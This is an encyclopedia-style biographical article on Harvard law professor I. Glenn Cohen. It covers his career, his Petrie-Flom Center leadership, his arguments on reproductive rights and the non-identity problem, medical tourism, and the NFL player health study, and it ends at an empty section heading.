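# I. Glenn Cohen, Harvard scholar of health law and bioethics

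## Education, government litigation and appointments at Harvard Law School

I. Glenn Cohen is a Canadian legal scholar who teaches at Harvard Law School and writes about bioethics and health law. He is the school's James A. Attwood and Leslie Williams Professor and directs its Petrie-Flom Center, which focuses on health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics. He was also one of the school's deputy deans as of August 2026, and he is a visiting professor at Columbia Law School in the fall of 2026. The Weatherhead Center's *I. Glenn Cohen* lists him as chair of the faculty committee of Harvard's Canada Program. He has written more than 300 articles and chapters and has written or edited more than 20 books, according to his Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Glenn Cohen*.

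Cohen works on bioethics and health law together. Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise, such as who should get a scarce organ, or whether a clinic may destroy a couple's embryos when one partner objects. Health law is the law governing care, insurers, drugs, devices, research and public health. The fields overlap, but a person can work in one without the other. For example, a philosopher can conclude that buying a kidney is wrong without knowing what the law forbids.

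Health law was a marginal subject in American law schools when Cohen was a student in the early 2000s. The way the field is organized is probably a large part of the reason. Contracts and torts are required first-year courses, each with a core of doctrine that judges developed over centuries, while health law is organized around an industry. A dispute over one hospital patient might depend on malpractice law, the wording of an insurance policy, antitrust law, or a rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, medical devices and the blood supply. A school could easily think its other courses already covered all of this.

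Health law was growing by the time Cohen had a permanent job. Harvard founded the Petrie-Flom Center in 2005, and in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which rewrote much of American health insurance law. Cohen and Benjamin Roin, who ran the center together in 2013, had an interest in promoting the field. In *Cohen Granted Tenure at Harvard Law School*, a March 2013 report in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, Cohen called the Act "a great insurance opportunity for lawyers" and said that the school hoped to hire more people in health law. Roin thought the field's growth was "inevitable" given the health industry's share of the economy.

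### Toronto, Harvard and the student writing

Cohen grew up in Montreal, where he attended a Jewish school with daily classes in English, French, Hebrew and Yiddish. He received a degree in bioethics (within philosophy) and psychology from the University of Toronto in 2000. According to a Harvard Law School profile from about 2023, he considered medicine and a philosophy Ph.D., but chose law after falling in love with debate. He still argues both sides in his work, which he compares in the same profile to playing chess against himself. He makes a move, looks for the other side's best reply, and continues until he understands the position, even if he cannot say that anyone has won.

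Cohen received his J.D. from Harvard in 2003. He won the Sears Prize for top first-year grades and was an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. In his third year he was also a teaching fellow for Justice, a course in moral reasoning that the political philosopher Michael Sandel created.

Between 2001 and 2003 Cohen published four pieces of student writing, and three of them deal with problems that he has kept returning to.

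The earliest, a short case comment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2001, concerned *J.B. v. M.B.*, a New Jersey dispute over frozen embryos. A couple had gone through in vitro fertilization, had a child, stored the remaining embryos and then divorced. The former wife wanted the embryos destroyed, but the former husband wanted to keep them for use with a future partner or donate them to an infertile couple, which he said the two had agreed to. New Jersey's Supreme Court sided with her. It said that courts would enforce agreements couples make at the clinic, but that either partner could change their mind until the embryos were used or destroyed. If the two then disagreed, the one who did not want to become a parent would ordinarily win.

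This is an odd contract because it binds both people only while both still want what it provides. It also rests on the assumption that avoiding genetic parenthood is important, even for a person who would never have to carry, raise or pay for the child. In two 2008 articles on genetic parenthood, Cohen examines whether people have a right not to become genetic parents and whether they can sign it away beforehand.

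"The Price of Everything, the Value of Nothing", a longer note in the same journal in 2003, was about commodification, or turning something into a good for sale. Critics of markets in kidneys or human eggs often conflate two objections: that poor sellers have no real choice, and that the sale itself degrades the thing sold or the way people value it. Higher pay and better safeguards might answer the first objection but would not address the second. Sandel is a well-known critic of such markets, and the note came out the year Cohen finished teaching for him, so he probably influenced it. Cohen now speaks of "some areas of overlap and disagreement" between them. Cohen returned to the subject in later articles on organ sales and in work on patients who go abroad to buy what they cannot get at home.

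The third piece, "Therapeutic Orphans, Pediatric Victims?", appeared in the *Food and Drug Law Journal* in 2003. "Therapeutic orphans" is an old term for children left out of drug companies' trials, which forces doctors to guess at doses. Congress had tried to address this with the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, which gives a company six more months of exclusive sales if it tests a drug in children at the FDA's request. But this also encourages companies to recruit children as research subjects, and children cannot consent for themselves. Cohen's article compared the new law with the existing protections for child subjects. Research ethics and the FDA became lasting interests of his, and he later co-edited *Human Subjects Research Regulation* (2014) and *FDA in the Twenty-First Century* (2015).

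"Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith" (2002), which Cohen wrote with Jonathan Blavin for the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, stands out because it isn't about medicine. The names in the title stand for three metaphors for the internet: Al Gore's information superhighway, the novelist William Gibson's cyberspace, and the law professor Jack Goldsmith's view that online activity happens in ordinary physical space, under ordinary law. The choice of metaphor has legal consequences. If a website is a place, for instance, an unwelcome visitor might be trespassing. The article shows an early interest in how courts fit old categories to new technology, though it would be a stretch to find Cohen's work on medical AI already present in it.

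### The clerkship and the Justice Department

After graduating, Cohen spent a year (2003–2004) as a law clerk to Judge Michael Boudin of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which hears federal appeals from most of New England and from Puerto Rico. David Barron, who had taught Cohen property law at Harvard, later became that court's chief judge.

From 2004 to 2006, Cohen was a lawyer on the Appellate Staff of the Justice Department's Civil Division. He joined through the Honors Program, which hires lawyers early in their careers. The Civil Division represents the federal government in lawsuits against it and challenges to its laws, and the Appellate Staff handles cases after a trial court has ruled. Its lawyers work from the written record, without calling witnesses. They file briefs arguing that the lower court was right or wrong about the law, then answer questions from a panel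 of judges, usually three, in a short oral argument. When the government loses, the staff also advises on whether to appeal, but the Solicitor General, who is in charge of the government's Supreme Court cases, decides.

According to his Harvard Law School profile, Cohen defended the federal government and its statutes before the circuit courts, both in written briefs and at oral argument. He also helped the Solicitor General's office write Supreme Court briefs and advised the Attorney General and other Justice Department officials on legal questions. The profile does not identify the cases, so it is unclear which statutes he defended or how the cases ended. It also does not mention him arguing before the Supreme Court.

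Lawyers in the government office where Cohen worked defend statutes whether or not they would have voted for them. The work probably suited him, since he likes to argue both sides of a question. He still helps with amicus briefs, which are written arguments that people who are not parties to a case submit to the court.

### From fellow to deputy dean

Cohen returned to Harvard in 2006 in the first group of academic fellows at the Petrie-Flom Center, which was then a year old. Such fellowships give young lawyers time to write before they apply to teach, and Cohen soon got a teaching job. In April 2008 the dean, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, announced three new assistant professors. The Harvard Crimson's *HLS Hires Three Young Profs* lists them as Cohen, Roin and the labor law scholar Benjamin Sachs. Cohen and Roin came straight from Petrie-Flom fellowships, which suggests that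 health law's standing at Harvard had changed quickly, or at least that the new center had done much to change it.

The newspaper described Cohen, who joined the faculty that fall, as a specialist in bioethics who wrote on pediatric research ethics, end-of-life decisions and agreements about embryos. These were roughly his topics as a student, plus that of "Negotiating Death", a 2004 article on using mediation when families and doctors disagree about a dying patient. He became a tenured full professor in the summer of 2013.

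Cohen was the youngest professor on the Harvard law faculty at the time when he arrived at 29, and again when he got tenure at 34. His Harvard Law School profile adds that he was "not the youngest in history". Alan Dershowitz, for example, became a full professor there at 28, in 1967. The biography on the Petrie-Flom Center's *I. Glenn Cohen* page omits that qualification, which makes the claim easy to misread, and ScholarLink's *Dr. Glenn Cohen*, an aggregator's page, wrongly calls him "the youngest full professor in the school's history".

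Cohen held the Attwood and Williams endowed chair by about 2023. Harvard's profiles don't list a starting year, so it is certain only that he received the chair in the decade after tenure. An endowed chair is a professorship funded by a donor's gift. It brings honor and usually money, but it is not a rank above full professor.

Cohen became deputy dean in 2020 at the request of Dean John Manning, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A deputy dean's duties depend on what the dean needs help running. The torts scholar John Goldberg, who was deputy dean from 2017 to 2022, oversaw curricular reform and developed the school's response to Covid-19, according to Harvard Law School's March 2024 announcement of a change of dean. Cohen drew on his field during the pandemic as he dealt with university committees, helped shape policy and explained to colleagues and students what scientists knew about the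 risks. He also trained professors to teach over Zoom and, after classes returned to campus, studied which online methods were worth keeping, such as polling and small-group exercises.

Much of Cohen's work as deputy dean is more routine. He and the other deputy dean, Molly Brady, were on a panel about course registration when news broke in March 2024 that Manning was leaving to become Harvard's interim provost, according to the Harvard Law Record's *Manning is New Interim Provost, while Goldberg takes interim Dean Role*. The article suggested that Goldberg might be a surprising choice for interim dean because he was chosen over both deputy deans. That November, The Harvard Crimson (2024) listed Cohen among the potential candidates for the permanent position, which went to Goldberg.

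Cohen is probably still deputy dean in late 2026. Harvard Law School's *Department Directory* listed Brady, Guy-Uriel Charles and Cohen as deputy deans in August 2026. But Columbia Law School's *Fall 2026 Faculty Directory* (2026) lists Cohen among its visiting faculty. The spring list from Columbia Law School (2026) does not, so the visit began with the fall term. His Columbia Law School profile, *I. Glenn Cohen*, calls him a visiting professor of law and gives no end date. Most of the other visitors have particular weekdays marked beside their office numbers and Cohen has none, which may mean that he is there full time. Professors often visit another school without giving up their posts at home, though it is hard to see how anyone could do much of a deputy dean's daily work from another city.

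### Teaching

Cohen, a former appellate lawyer, also teaches civil procedure, a standard first-year course on the rules for how a lawsuit moves from complaint to judgment. When a student gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, he borrows a line from his teacher Daniel Meltzer: "Try something shorter, and different." His other courses have included medical ethics, which Roin described in 2013 as always over-enrolled, and one on bioethics and film. In the fall of 2025 he led Harvard's workshop on health law, bioethics and biotechnology. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Fall 2025 Health Law Workshops* (2025), scholars from many disciplines present new work there, and graduate students can attend for credit.

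Cohen has reached far more people online. He is the faculty lead for Zero-L, a course that teaches incoming students what to expect in law school (first-years are "1Ls", hence the name). Manning came up with the idea. Cohen knew the problem it addresses, because his parents did not finish high school and he was the first in his family to go to college. Harvard built Zero-L for its own incoming students, then offered it free to every US law school in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted students' preparation. The announcement, dated May 20, appears in *Latest from Harvard Law News Staff*. More than half of all US law schools have since used the course, presumably in large part because of the free offer.

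Cohen created *Bioethics: The Law, Medicine, and Ethics of Reproductive Technologies and Genetics*, a free course for the general public on HarvardX, the university's online platform. Harvard puts its audience at more than 100,000 students. Free online courses usually lose most of their students, so the number who finished is probably much smaller. In 2017, the law school's student government gave him its Teaching and Advising Award.

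## Arguments about reproduction and medical travel

By the time Cohen joined the Harvard faculty in 2008, he was publishing on whether anyone has a right not to become a parent, the question behind *J.B. v. M.B.*, the embryo case from his student days. Courts often assumed that the US Constitution protects such a right and used it to settle disputes over frozen embryos. Cohen thought they were treating several different rights as one.

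### Genetic, gestational and legal parenthood

A genetic parent supplies the sperm or egg, a gestational parent carries the pregnancy, and a legal parent has the legal rights and duties of parenthood, such as custody and child support. Most mothers are all three, but a sperm donor is usually only a genetic parent, and an adoptive parent is only a legal one.

In *The Constitution and the Rights Not to Procreate* (2008), Cohen distinguished possible rights not to be a genetic, gestational or legal parent. He argued that the Supreme Court's decisions clearly protected a right not to be a gestational parent, but did not require a right to avoid genetic parenthood when it comes without pregnancy or legal duties. Even if such a right existed, he argued, a law that infringed it might survive constitutional review, and people might be able to waive it in advance, as they can many other rights. He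 also argued that the Constitution restrains governments, and a dispute between former partners involves no government action. This last argument is the most doubtful, because a judge has to decide the dispute, and in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court treated a court's enforcement of a private racial covenant as government action, although later courts have rarely extended that ruling.

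If the Constitution doesn't settle the matter, legislatures and state courts have to. Cohen (2008) considered what they should do in *The Right Not to Be a Genetic Parent?* Suppose a couple freezes embryos and then divorces, and the woman wants to use them but the man objects. She would carry the pregnancy, and the law could free him from child support. But a child with his genes would exist, and other people might regard him as the father whatever the law said. Cohen calls this harm "attributional parenthood" and thinks it is serious enough to justify a legal right.

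However, Cohen would let people give up that right in a signed agreement, which the New Jersey court would not. If the husband had agreed at the clinic that his wife could use the embryos after a divorce, Cohen would hold him to it, with safeguards to improve the quality of consent. If the couple had signed nothing, the embryos would normally stay unused. Cohen suggests perhaps making an exception when one partner could otherwise never have a genetic child.

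That exception might have helped Natallie Evans, a British woman whose cancer treatment left her infertile. Her embryos were her only chance of having genetically related children, but in April 2007 she lost her last attempt to stop their destruction. Smajdor (2007), in *Deciding the fate of disputed embryos*, wrote that such disputes confuse different kinds of parenthood, a point Cohen also made a year later. But she was more skeptical about the harm, arguing that the physical and financial burdens of forced parenthood are objective, while the psychological harm of having a genetic child is subjective. The harm of attributional parenthood seems mostly subjective in this sense. It could still be real, as stigma is, but it is less obvious why it should usually outweigh the other partner's wish for a child.

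Other scholars object to the contracts, arguing that people filling in clinic forms are hopeful about having a baby and may be bad at predicting what they will want after a divorce. On this view, reproductive freedom includes the freedom to decide when the choice arises.

Where no contract settles the dispute, most American courts now reach results close to Cohen's default rule. Knouse (2021) reports in *Reproductive Indeterminacy and Rights Discourse in Frozen Embryo Disputes* that courts weigh the partners' interests, and that the one who wants to avoid procreation ordinarily wins unless the other has no "reasonable" path to parenthood without the embryos. Knouse objects that judges sort people into fertile and sterile when most of them are somewhere in between. She gives a live birth rate of only 41–43% for in vitro fertilization (IVF), even for women under 35. Cohen's exception has the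 same weakness, perhaps in a worse form, because it requires someone to show that genetic parenthood would be impossible, not just unlikely.

### Why a ban cannot benefit the child it prevents

Cohen next challenged a much more common argument. Governments often say they are protecting the children who would otherwise be born when they restrict who may use fertility treatment, forbid incest between adult siblings, ban the sale of eggs or fund abstinence education. In two articles from 2011 and 2012, *Regulating Reproduction* and *Beyond Best Interests*, Cohen argued that this justification almost always fails.

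The phrase "best interests of the child" comes from family law, where it makes sense. As the law professor Brian Bix explained in a favorable 2012 review for Jotwell, a judge in a custody case compares two futures for the same child, one with the mother and one with the father. Rules about conception rarely allow that comparison because of the non-identity problem, which is that it is hard to say a choice harms the person born if it changes who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

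Take a ban on anonymous sperm donation, which supporters defend on the ground that children suffer when they cannot learn who their donor was:

1. A particular child comes from a particular egg and a particular sperm. With a different donor, or the same donor in a different month, the parents would almost certainly have a different child.
2. The ban changes who donates. Some men drop out, so their would-be recipients choose someone else, wait longer or give up.
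3. A girl whom an anonymous donor would have fathered therefore doesn't get a better life with a known donor. She never exists, and perhaps another child exists instead.
4. To say that anonymity harmed her, one has to say that she would have been better off without it. But without it she would not have been born.
5. So unless her life is so bad that it is not worth living, the state cannot defend the ban as a benefit to her.

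Cohen points out that courts already reason this way in "wrongful life" suits, in which a disabled child claims that a doctor's negligence led to the child's birth. Nearly all courts refuse to call being born an injury. The law professor Kimberly Mutcherson cited *Procanik v. Cillo*, a 1984 New Jersey case, as a counterexample. *Burying Best Interests of the Resulting Child* (2012), Cohen's reply to three critics, argues that the court did not accept birth itself as the harm, since it awarded the child's extraordinary medical costs but refused damages for an impaired childhood.

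The argument does not cover every child affected by a choice made before birth. Cohen borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a criminal who hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to go off in six years. The victims do not exist yet, but they will exist whether or not the state punishes the bomber, so the law can protect them. Environmental damage and injuries to a fetus are similar.

Cohen also considers "imperfect" non-identity cases, in which some of the same children would be born with or without the rule. He imagines two men, Jason and Tony, who each need an egg. Jason's provider would give the same egg at the same time for free, while Tony's would provide one only if paid. A ban on egg sales could benefit Jason's child, but it would prevent Tony's from being born. Cohen doubts that the possible benefit is enough to justify a ban, because the ban would burden everyone for the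 sake of a small and hypothetical group of children.

For *Sperm Donor Anonymity and Compensation* (2016), Cohen and his co-authors surveyed current donors at a large American sperm bank. Of the anonymous donors in their sample, 29% said they would stop donating if the law put their names in a registry open to the children at 18. Cohen's argument can still hold even if most donors continue, because if fewer donors mean different matches or even a short delay, a different sperm will reach the egg and a different child will be born.

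### What else could justify the rules

Cohen argues that the state needs a different reason to regulate reproduction, not that it may never do so. He examines seven possible reasons across the two articles.

One approach is to aim for a better-off population without claiming that any individual gains. That avoids the non-identity problem, but Cohen thinks the reasoning would justify too much. If the state may replace some possible children with happier ones, it seems that it could also require parents to enhance their children. He finds the approach uncomfortably similar to eugenics.

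Another argument for these laws is that an act can wrong people even if it leaves them better off overall. In a well-known example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a rich man drops gold from a plane onto people below and breaks someone's arm. The victim ends up richer but still has a complaint. Cohen spends about twenty pages on Shiffrin's view and rejects it as a basis for these laws. He also considers laws that protect public morality or encourage parental virtue.

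Cohen finds burdens on third parties, which he calls reproductive externalities, the most promising reason for regulating reproduction. Taxpayers might have a complaint, for instance, if a practice reliably led to very expensive public care. But he calls this reason the "best of a bad lot" and thinks it would justify far fewer rules than now exist. He also objects that appeals to children's welfare let people who disagree about family, sex and eugenics avoid defending the real reason for a law.

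Alvaré (2012), in *A Response to Professor I. Glenn Cohen's "Regulating Reproduction"*, accepted that the best-interests argument has a technical flaw but wanted to keep the rules. She saw them as a way of telling would-be parents, before conception, to become the fit parents the law will later expect them to be. Cohen asked why the state should care about fitness before conception. He argued that appealing to the welfare of the resulting children brings back the original flaw, and that the claim that people who are careless before conception will be careless afterward needs evidence. Even with that evidence, he thought, the state might be justified in giving people information but not in banning anonymous donation.

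Mutcherson objected more broadly that Cohen's work missed what people do before conceiving for the sake of a child who doesn't exist yet, such as taking vitamins, moving to better school districts and quitting smoking. He answered that he was writing about laws that change when, whether or with whom people conceive, and that these examples do not seem to do that. But a man who spends six months quitting smoking before he tries for a baby does change when he conceives. Cohen gives a better answer elsewhere in the reply, where he says he is asking what the state may do, not what a good parent would do. The two can differ, just as most lies are legal even though lying is usually wrong.

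Some philosophers reject the non-identity problem. Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, argues that parents who choose an embryo that will be blind over one that will be sighted harm "their child", whoever that turns out to be. Cohen had already addressed a related view, which compares a couple's "first child" under each choice. He imagined parents with two embryos, one of which would become a deaf boy and the other a hearing girl. If they implant only the boy, then on the birth-order view they have harmed their first child. If they have the girl first and the boy later, he is their second child and the complaint no longer applies, though his life may be exactly the same.

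That example is a stronger objection to the birth-order view than to Räsänen's, which need not depend on who is born first. But neither view helps justify a government rule against single people or women over 50 using IVF, because if the rule works, no child is born who could be better off.

### The dispute with Naomi Cahn over donor registries

The law professor Naomi Cahn is among the leading supporters of ending donor anonymity. Cahn (2012), in *The New Kinship*, proposed a legal framework for donor families that would let children from the same donor connect with one another. Cohen replied in the same journal with "Rethinking Sperm-Donor Anonymity". His summary, which the blog post *Anonymous Gametes* (2011) reproduces, gives four objections to the mandatory registries that Cahn favored:

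- Donors and parents who want openness can already choose an open-identity program, so there is no need to impose one on everybody.
- The claim that anonymity harms the children runs into the non-identity problem.
- Cahn compares donation with adoption when she could equally compare it with sex. Plenty of children from brief relationships don't know their fathers either, and nobody proposes a national registry of one-night stands.
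- The registries wait for a child to ask, and a child whose parents keep the secret never will. A registry that contacted the children would work better, and if people recoil from that, they should look again at the milder version.

Cohen concluded that countries with such registries should abolish them. The one-night-stand registry was satire in the manner of Jonathan Swift. In *New Paper on Sperm Donor Anonymity and Mandatory Paternal Testing*, Cohen (2013) announced a follow-up paper that extended the comparison to paternity testing for children conceived through sex.

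In *The New “ART” of Family*, Cahn addressed the non-identity objection, writing that the law should care about the child who exists rather than hypothetical children. Sperm banks also change who gets born whenever they tighten or loosen their screening, and nobody counts the children who are never born as an objection. She accepted that a ban could raise prices and drive some donors away, but noted that many would still donate for more money. Earlier, in *What’s Right About Knowing?* (2017), she had welcomed the donor experiment as useful evidence.

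Her first point is right about people who are already alive. Opening old records to a 30-year-old doesn't affect who was conceived, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise, although it might break a promise to the donor. Her point gives less support to a ban on future anonymous donations, because a ban affects who will exist. To defend the ban, she needs a reason other than harm, such as a right to know that holds whatever its effect on welfare.

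Charles (2026), in *Arguments and Analogies*, defends such a right and responds directly to the satire. She argues that a registry of sexual partners would intrude on intimate relations between adults, while a donor registry affects the relation between parent and child, which the state has more freedom to regulate. Donation also involves third parties, as adoption does, and is usually a commercial sale. States require sperm banks to test for HIV, but nobody would require couples to be tested before having sex.

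This is probably the best reply to the one-night-stand argument, because it gives a reason other than genetics for treating the cases differently. But it is a better argument that the state may regulate sperm banks than that it should regulate them in this way. An HIV test protects the woman who receives the sperm as well as any child. Cohen could still say that willing parents and donors should be free to choose anonymity, though in practice they may not have that choice for long. As Cahn notes, sperm banks can no longer guarantee that a donor's children won't find him. Cohen returned to the wider critique in a 2019 handbook chapter, *The Regulation of Reproduction and Best Interests Analysis*.

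### Patients who cross borders

Strict rules at home give people a reason to seek care abroad, and Cohen was studying medical tourism in the same years. He sorts the services by where they are legal. A hip replacement is legal both at home and abroad. Buying a kidney is illegal almost everywhere, so the patient usually breaks the law in both countries. Assisted suicide and paid surrogacy are illegal in many patients' home countries but legal in some of the countries they visit. Cohen calls travel for this last kind of service circumvention tourism.

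When patients travel for legal treatments, the main concerns are safety and money. Cohen's "Protecting Patients with Passports" (2010) deals with the quality of care and with what happens when an operation goes wrong. If an American is injured in a hospital in India, for example, a US court may lack jurisdiction over the surgeon or decide that the case belongs in India. People who pay for themselves can choose to take that risk for a lower price, but the risk is harder to defend when an insurer pushes them to go.

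In "Medical Tourism, Access to Health Care, and Global Justice" (2011), Cohen also asked when medical tourism leaves poor people in destination countries with less care. The answer depends, among other things, on whether doctors stop treating local patients, whether the country can train more doctors, and whether the profits reach the public health system. Medical tourism could even help local patients if it keeps doctors from emigrating. So Cohen did not think one could condemn it in general, and good evidence on these points was scarce.

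"Circumvention Tourism" (2012) examines whether a country may punish its citizens for something they did in a country where it was legal. International law generally allows this, since a state may regulate its nationals abroad. It is harder to say whether a state should do so, and Cohen's answer depends on why it bans the act.

Suppose parents take their daughter abroad for genital cutting. She cannot consent, the whole family belongs to the home country, and she will live there with the injury. Every reason for protecting her at home still applies abroad. Britain's Female Genital Mutilation Act 2003 accordingly covers acts in other countries.

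Suppose a dying man travels from England to Switzerland for an assisted suicide. He is an adult who has chosen both to die and to leave the country whose law would stop him. England has a weaker case for applying its ban to him if the ban exists to protect people from their own bad decisions, and a stronger one if the worry is that relatives are pressuring him. In 2010 English prosecutors published guidance that counts a helper's compassion as a reason against prosecution.

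The non-identity problem also applies to surrogacy. If a country bans surrogacy for the sake of the resulting children, its argument for punishing travelers is no better than its argument for the ban at home, because those children would otherwise not exist. Once a child has been born abroad, though, that child has the same interests as any other. Refusing to recognize the parents or grant citizenship could do real harm, so a best-interests argument is valid here but counts against the restriction.

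Guido Pennings, a Belgian bioethicist, had defended a more permissive view in "Reproductive Tourism as Moral Pluralism in Motion" (2002). He saw travel as a safety valve that lets the majority keep its law while the minority gets treatment elsewhere, so the two can live together more peacefully. His argument is attractive for fertility treatment, where people disagree in good faith and the patients are willing adults. It doesn't help the girl whose parents take her abroad, and it favors people who can afford the trip. Cohen covered medical travel as a whole in his book *Patients with Passports* (2014).

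### Abortion, IVF and embryo selection after Dobbs

In June 2022 the Supreme Court held in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. Cohen had called it unquestionable in 2008 that the Court protects a right not to be a gestational parent, and *Dobbs* removed much of the support for that premise. The Court's contraception rulings still stand, but they don't give someone who is already pregnant a right to end the pregnancy. Cohen's narrower claim, that the Constitution does not require a right to avoid genetic parenthood, is if anything easier to defend now.

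*Dobbs* also made circumvention tourism an American problem, since people in states that ban abortion travel to states that allow it. Cohen discussed this in "Travel to Other States for Abortion after Dobbs" (2022). Awkwardly, his theory implies that if a state sincerely regards a fetus as a person, its reasons for applying its ban to residents who travel look more like those in the genital cutting case than those in the assisted suicide case. Anyone who rejects the state's view of the fetus can reject this conclusion. American states also face limits that countries do not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Dobbs* that the constitutional right to interstate travel would prevent a state from barring such trips.

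IVF is legally vulnerable because clinics create, freeze and discard embryos. Cohen, Judith Daar and Eli Adashi wrote about this risk in the medical journal JAMA in 2022. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that the state's law on the wrongful death of children covers frozen embryos, and several clinics paused treatment until the legislature gave them immunity. Such a ruling also complicates Cohen's rule for divorcing couples, because leaving embryos unused looks like a neutral default only if the law doesn't regard them as children.

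Companies now sell genetic scores that rank a couple's embryos by their risk of disease. Cohen's 2012 reply to Mutcherson distinguishes between wanting the best for the children one has and wanting to have the best children, and choosing the top-ranked embryo is the second. The child who is born gains nothing from the choice except existence, so the state cannot use that child's interests to forbid or require the test. This argument would not cover damage from the biopsy, which would injure an embryo that the parents then implant. Cohen wrote that parents who select may really be doing it for themselves, and that he was not sure there is anything inherently wrong with that.

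## Leading the Petrie-Flom Center, public work and honors

Cohen did much of this writing while running the Petrie-Flom Center. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, founded the center in 2005 with gifts from the corporate lawyer Joseph Flom and the Petrie Foundation, though some online profiles call Cohen its founder. In The Practice's *Building a Home for Health Law* (2026), Cohen recalls that health law was then "kind of a backwater" and that the center was supposed to get professors across the country, not just at Harvard, to take the field seriously.

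Cohen became codirector of the Petrie-Flom Center in 2009, three years after he arrived as one of its first fellows. He later shared the job with Benjamin Roin, and he has been the only faculty director since Roin left for MIT in about 2014. An executive director handles daily operations. Holly Fernandez Lynch, another of the first fellows, held that job from 2012 to 2017. Carmel Shachar followed her, and Susannah Baruch took over in 2023.

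### From fellowships to sponsored research

In its early years the center mostly paid people to write. Academic fellows like Cohen got two years of support, and Harvard professors in other fields could get summer grants to work on health law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Reports* show that by 2011 former fellows had jobs at Harvard, Berkeley, UCLA, Cornell and three other law schools. This is probably the best evidence that the center changed the field, because a new professor may teach health law for decades. Some fellows would presumably have found teaching jobs anyway. But Shachar says that as a prospective student she didn't apply to several great law schools because nobody there specialized in the subject.

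By 2015 the center had stopped taking new academic fellows and was doing more sponsored research, in which outside funders pay for work on agreed topics. This made larger projects possible but gave funders more say over what the center studies. The student fellowship has continued. Any Harvard graduate student can apply to spend a year on a research paper, and each fellow now gets a mentor from a related industry.

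The center usually turns its annual conference into a book. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the editors choose 25 to 30 authors from a large pool of abstracts, and the authors attend a one-day writing workshop. The process takes about two years. The 2023 conference, on how private law such as contracts and torts could improve health care, became *Health Law as Private Law* (2025). The center had published 14 of these books by mid-2024, which helps explain how Cohen has written or edited more than 20 books.

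The center also publishes work more quickly on Bill of Health, a blog it started in September 2012. More than a million people visited the blog in the 2021–2022 fiscal year. In 2014 the center launched the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* with Duke, Stanford and Oxford University Press. The journal is peer-reviewed and free to read, and Cohen is one of its three editors-in-chief.

### Football players and their doctors

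In 2011 the National Football League and the players' union agreed to set aside $11 million a year for medical research. The union used part of this money to create the Football Players Health Study at Harvard, which began in 2014. Most of the study was medical, but Cohen and Lynch led a law and ethics project with a three-year budget of $1,257,045. The study paid 20% of Cohen's salary, 30% of Lynch's and the full salary of Christopher Deubert, the lead author. Under the contract, the union could review drafts only to check for confidential information.

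The main result was *Protecting and Promoting the Health of NFL Players* (Deubert, Cohen and Lynch, 2016), a 493-page report with 76 recommendations. It covers what 20 groups owe the players, including coaches, agents, families and fans. Deubert, Cohen and Lynch proposed, for example, that a player with a concussion not count against his team's 53-man roster until he recovered, so the team would have less reason to hurry him back. They also wanted the league to publish its injury data and to stop treating health as a bargaining chip in labor negotiations.

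Their main recommendation concerned team doctors, who treat players but also tell the club whether those players are fit to play. The club and the player usually both want the player to be healthy, but the club can end his contract if the doctor finds that he is not in good enough condition. This gives the player a reason to hide an injury from the doctor treating him.

Deubert and colleagues proposed that a committee of medical experts, half picked by the league and half by the union, choose, review and, if necessary, dismiss the doctors and trainers who treat players. The treating doctors would also decide when an injured player was medically ready to return. Each club could hire a separate doctor to evaluate players for business purposes, but that doctor could not treat them. The club would still get regular written reports on players' health from the treating staff.

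The authors compared this to organ donation. Doctors who declare a patient dead are not allowed to transplant that patient's organs, because a quick declaration benefits the person waiting for a kidney but not the dying patient. The rule applies even to doctors who swear the conflict would never affect them, since nobody could prove it either way.

The NFL objected strongly. Miller (2016), the league's executive vice president for health and safety, called the plan "untenable and impractical" and wrote that the report had no evidence of an actual conflict. He made several arguments:

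- The report relied on interviews with only 13 unnamed players, and plenty of other players had praised their medical staff.
- The league's labor agreement already said that a club doctor's primary duty in providing care is to the player.
- Players had filed few malpractice suits or grievances.
- In ten years, no club had replaced its medical staff because it changed head coaches.
- Deubert had worked for a lawyer who had sued the league.

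Cohen and his co-authors answered nine days later in a letter on the Football Players Health Study website (2016). They pointed out that "primary" does not mean "exclusive" and that the clause covers medical care, not a doctor's advice to the club. They wrote that the interviews only illustrated an argument based on how clubs employ doctors, and that 13 other publications had described much the same conflict. The league already required an independent neurologist to clear players after a concussion. They also said that Miller had misread the plan when he warned that doctors would have to treat players from written summaries, because the treating doctors would write those summaries themselves.

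The letter did not address Miller's complaint about Deubert, though the report had disclosed Deubert's earlier cases in detail. It included a complaint that the NFL had refused to let the authors interview club doctors. That refusal makes it harder to blame the authors for leaving out the doctors' views.

The team doctors' professional society, NFLPS (2016), did not dispute that its members have two roles, but denied that this is a real conflict of interest. Both sides cited an Associated Press survey of 100 players. Asked whether teams, coaches and team doctors have players' best interests in mind on health, 47 said yes, 39 said no and 14 were unsure or did not answer. The survey is weak evidence for either side because the question grouped team doctors with teams and coaches.

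I think the authors were right that the conflict exists, but they did not show how often it leads to worse care.

Their organ-donation comparison explains why they thought they didn't need to, but the frequency matters to a league deciding whether to rebuild its medical system. Miller's figures don't establish it either, because players who depend on a club for their jobs have good reason not to sue its doctors, and a doctor can keep a job through several head coaches and still feel pressure from the club.

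The *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, published a shorter version of the proposal with comments from outside experts. All the commenters except the doctors' society agreed that there was a conflict. Arthur Caplan and two colleagues wanted to go further and have players find and pay for their own doctors. In *A Response to Commentaries*, Cohen, Lynch and Deubert (2016) replied that employers should pay for injuries at work, and that outside doctors could hardly attend every practice and away game. They conceded that some players would still hide injuries under their plan, because the club would still receive medical information.

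The league did not adopt the split, and clubs kept their own doctors under the 2020 labor agreement. Cohen's part of the study, which ended in May 2017, also produced a comparison of the NFL with five other sports leagues and an article on which medical and genetic tests a team may lawfully give its players.

### Psychedelics

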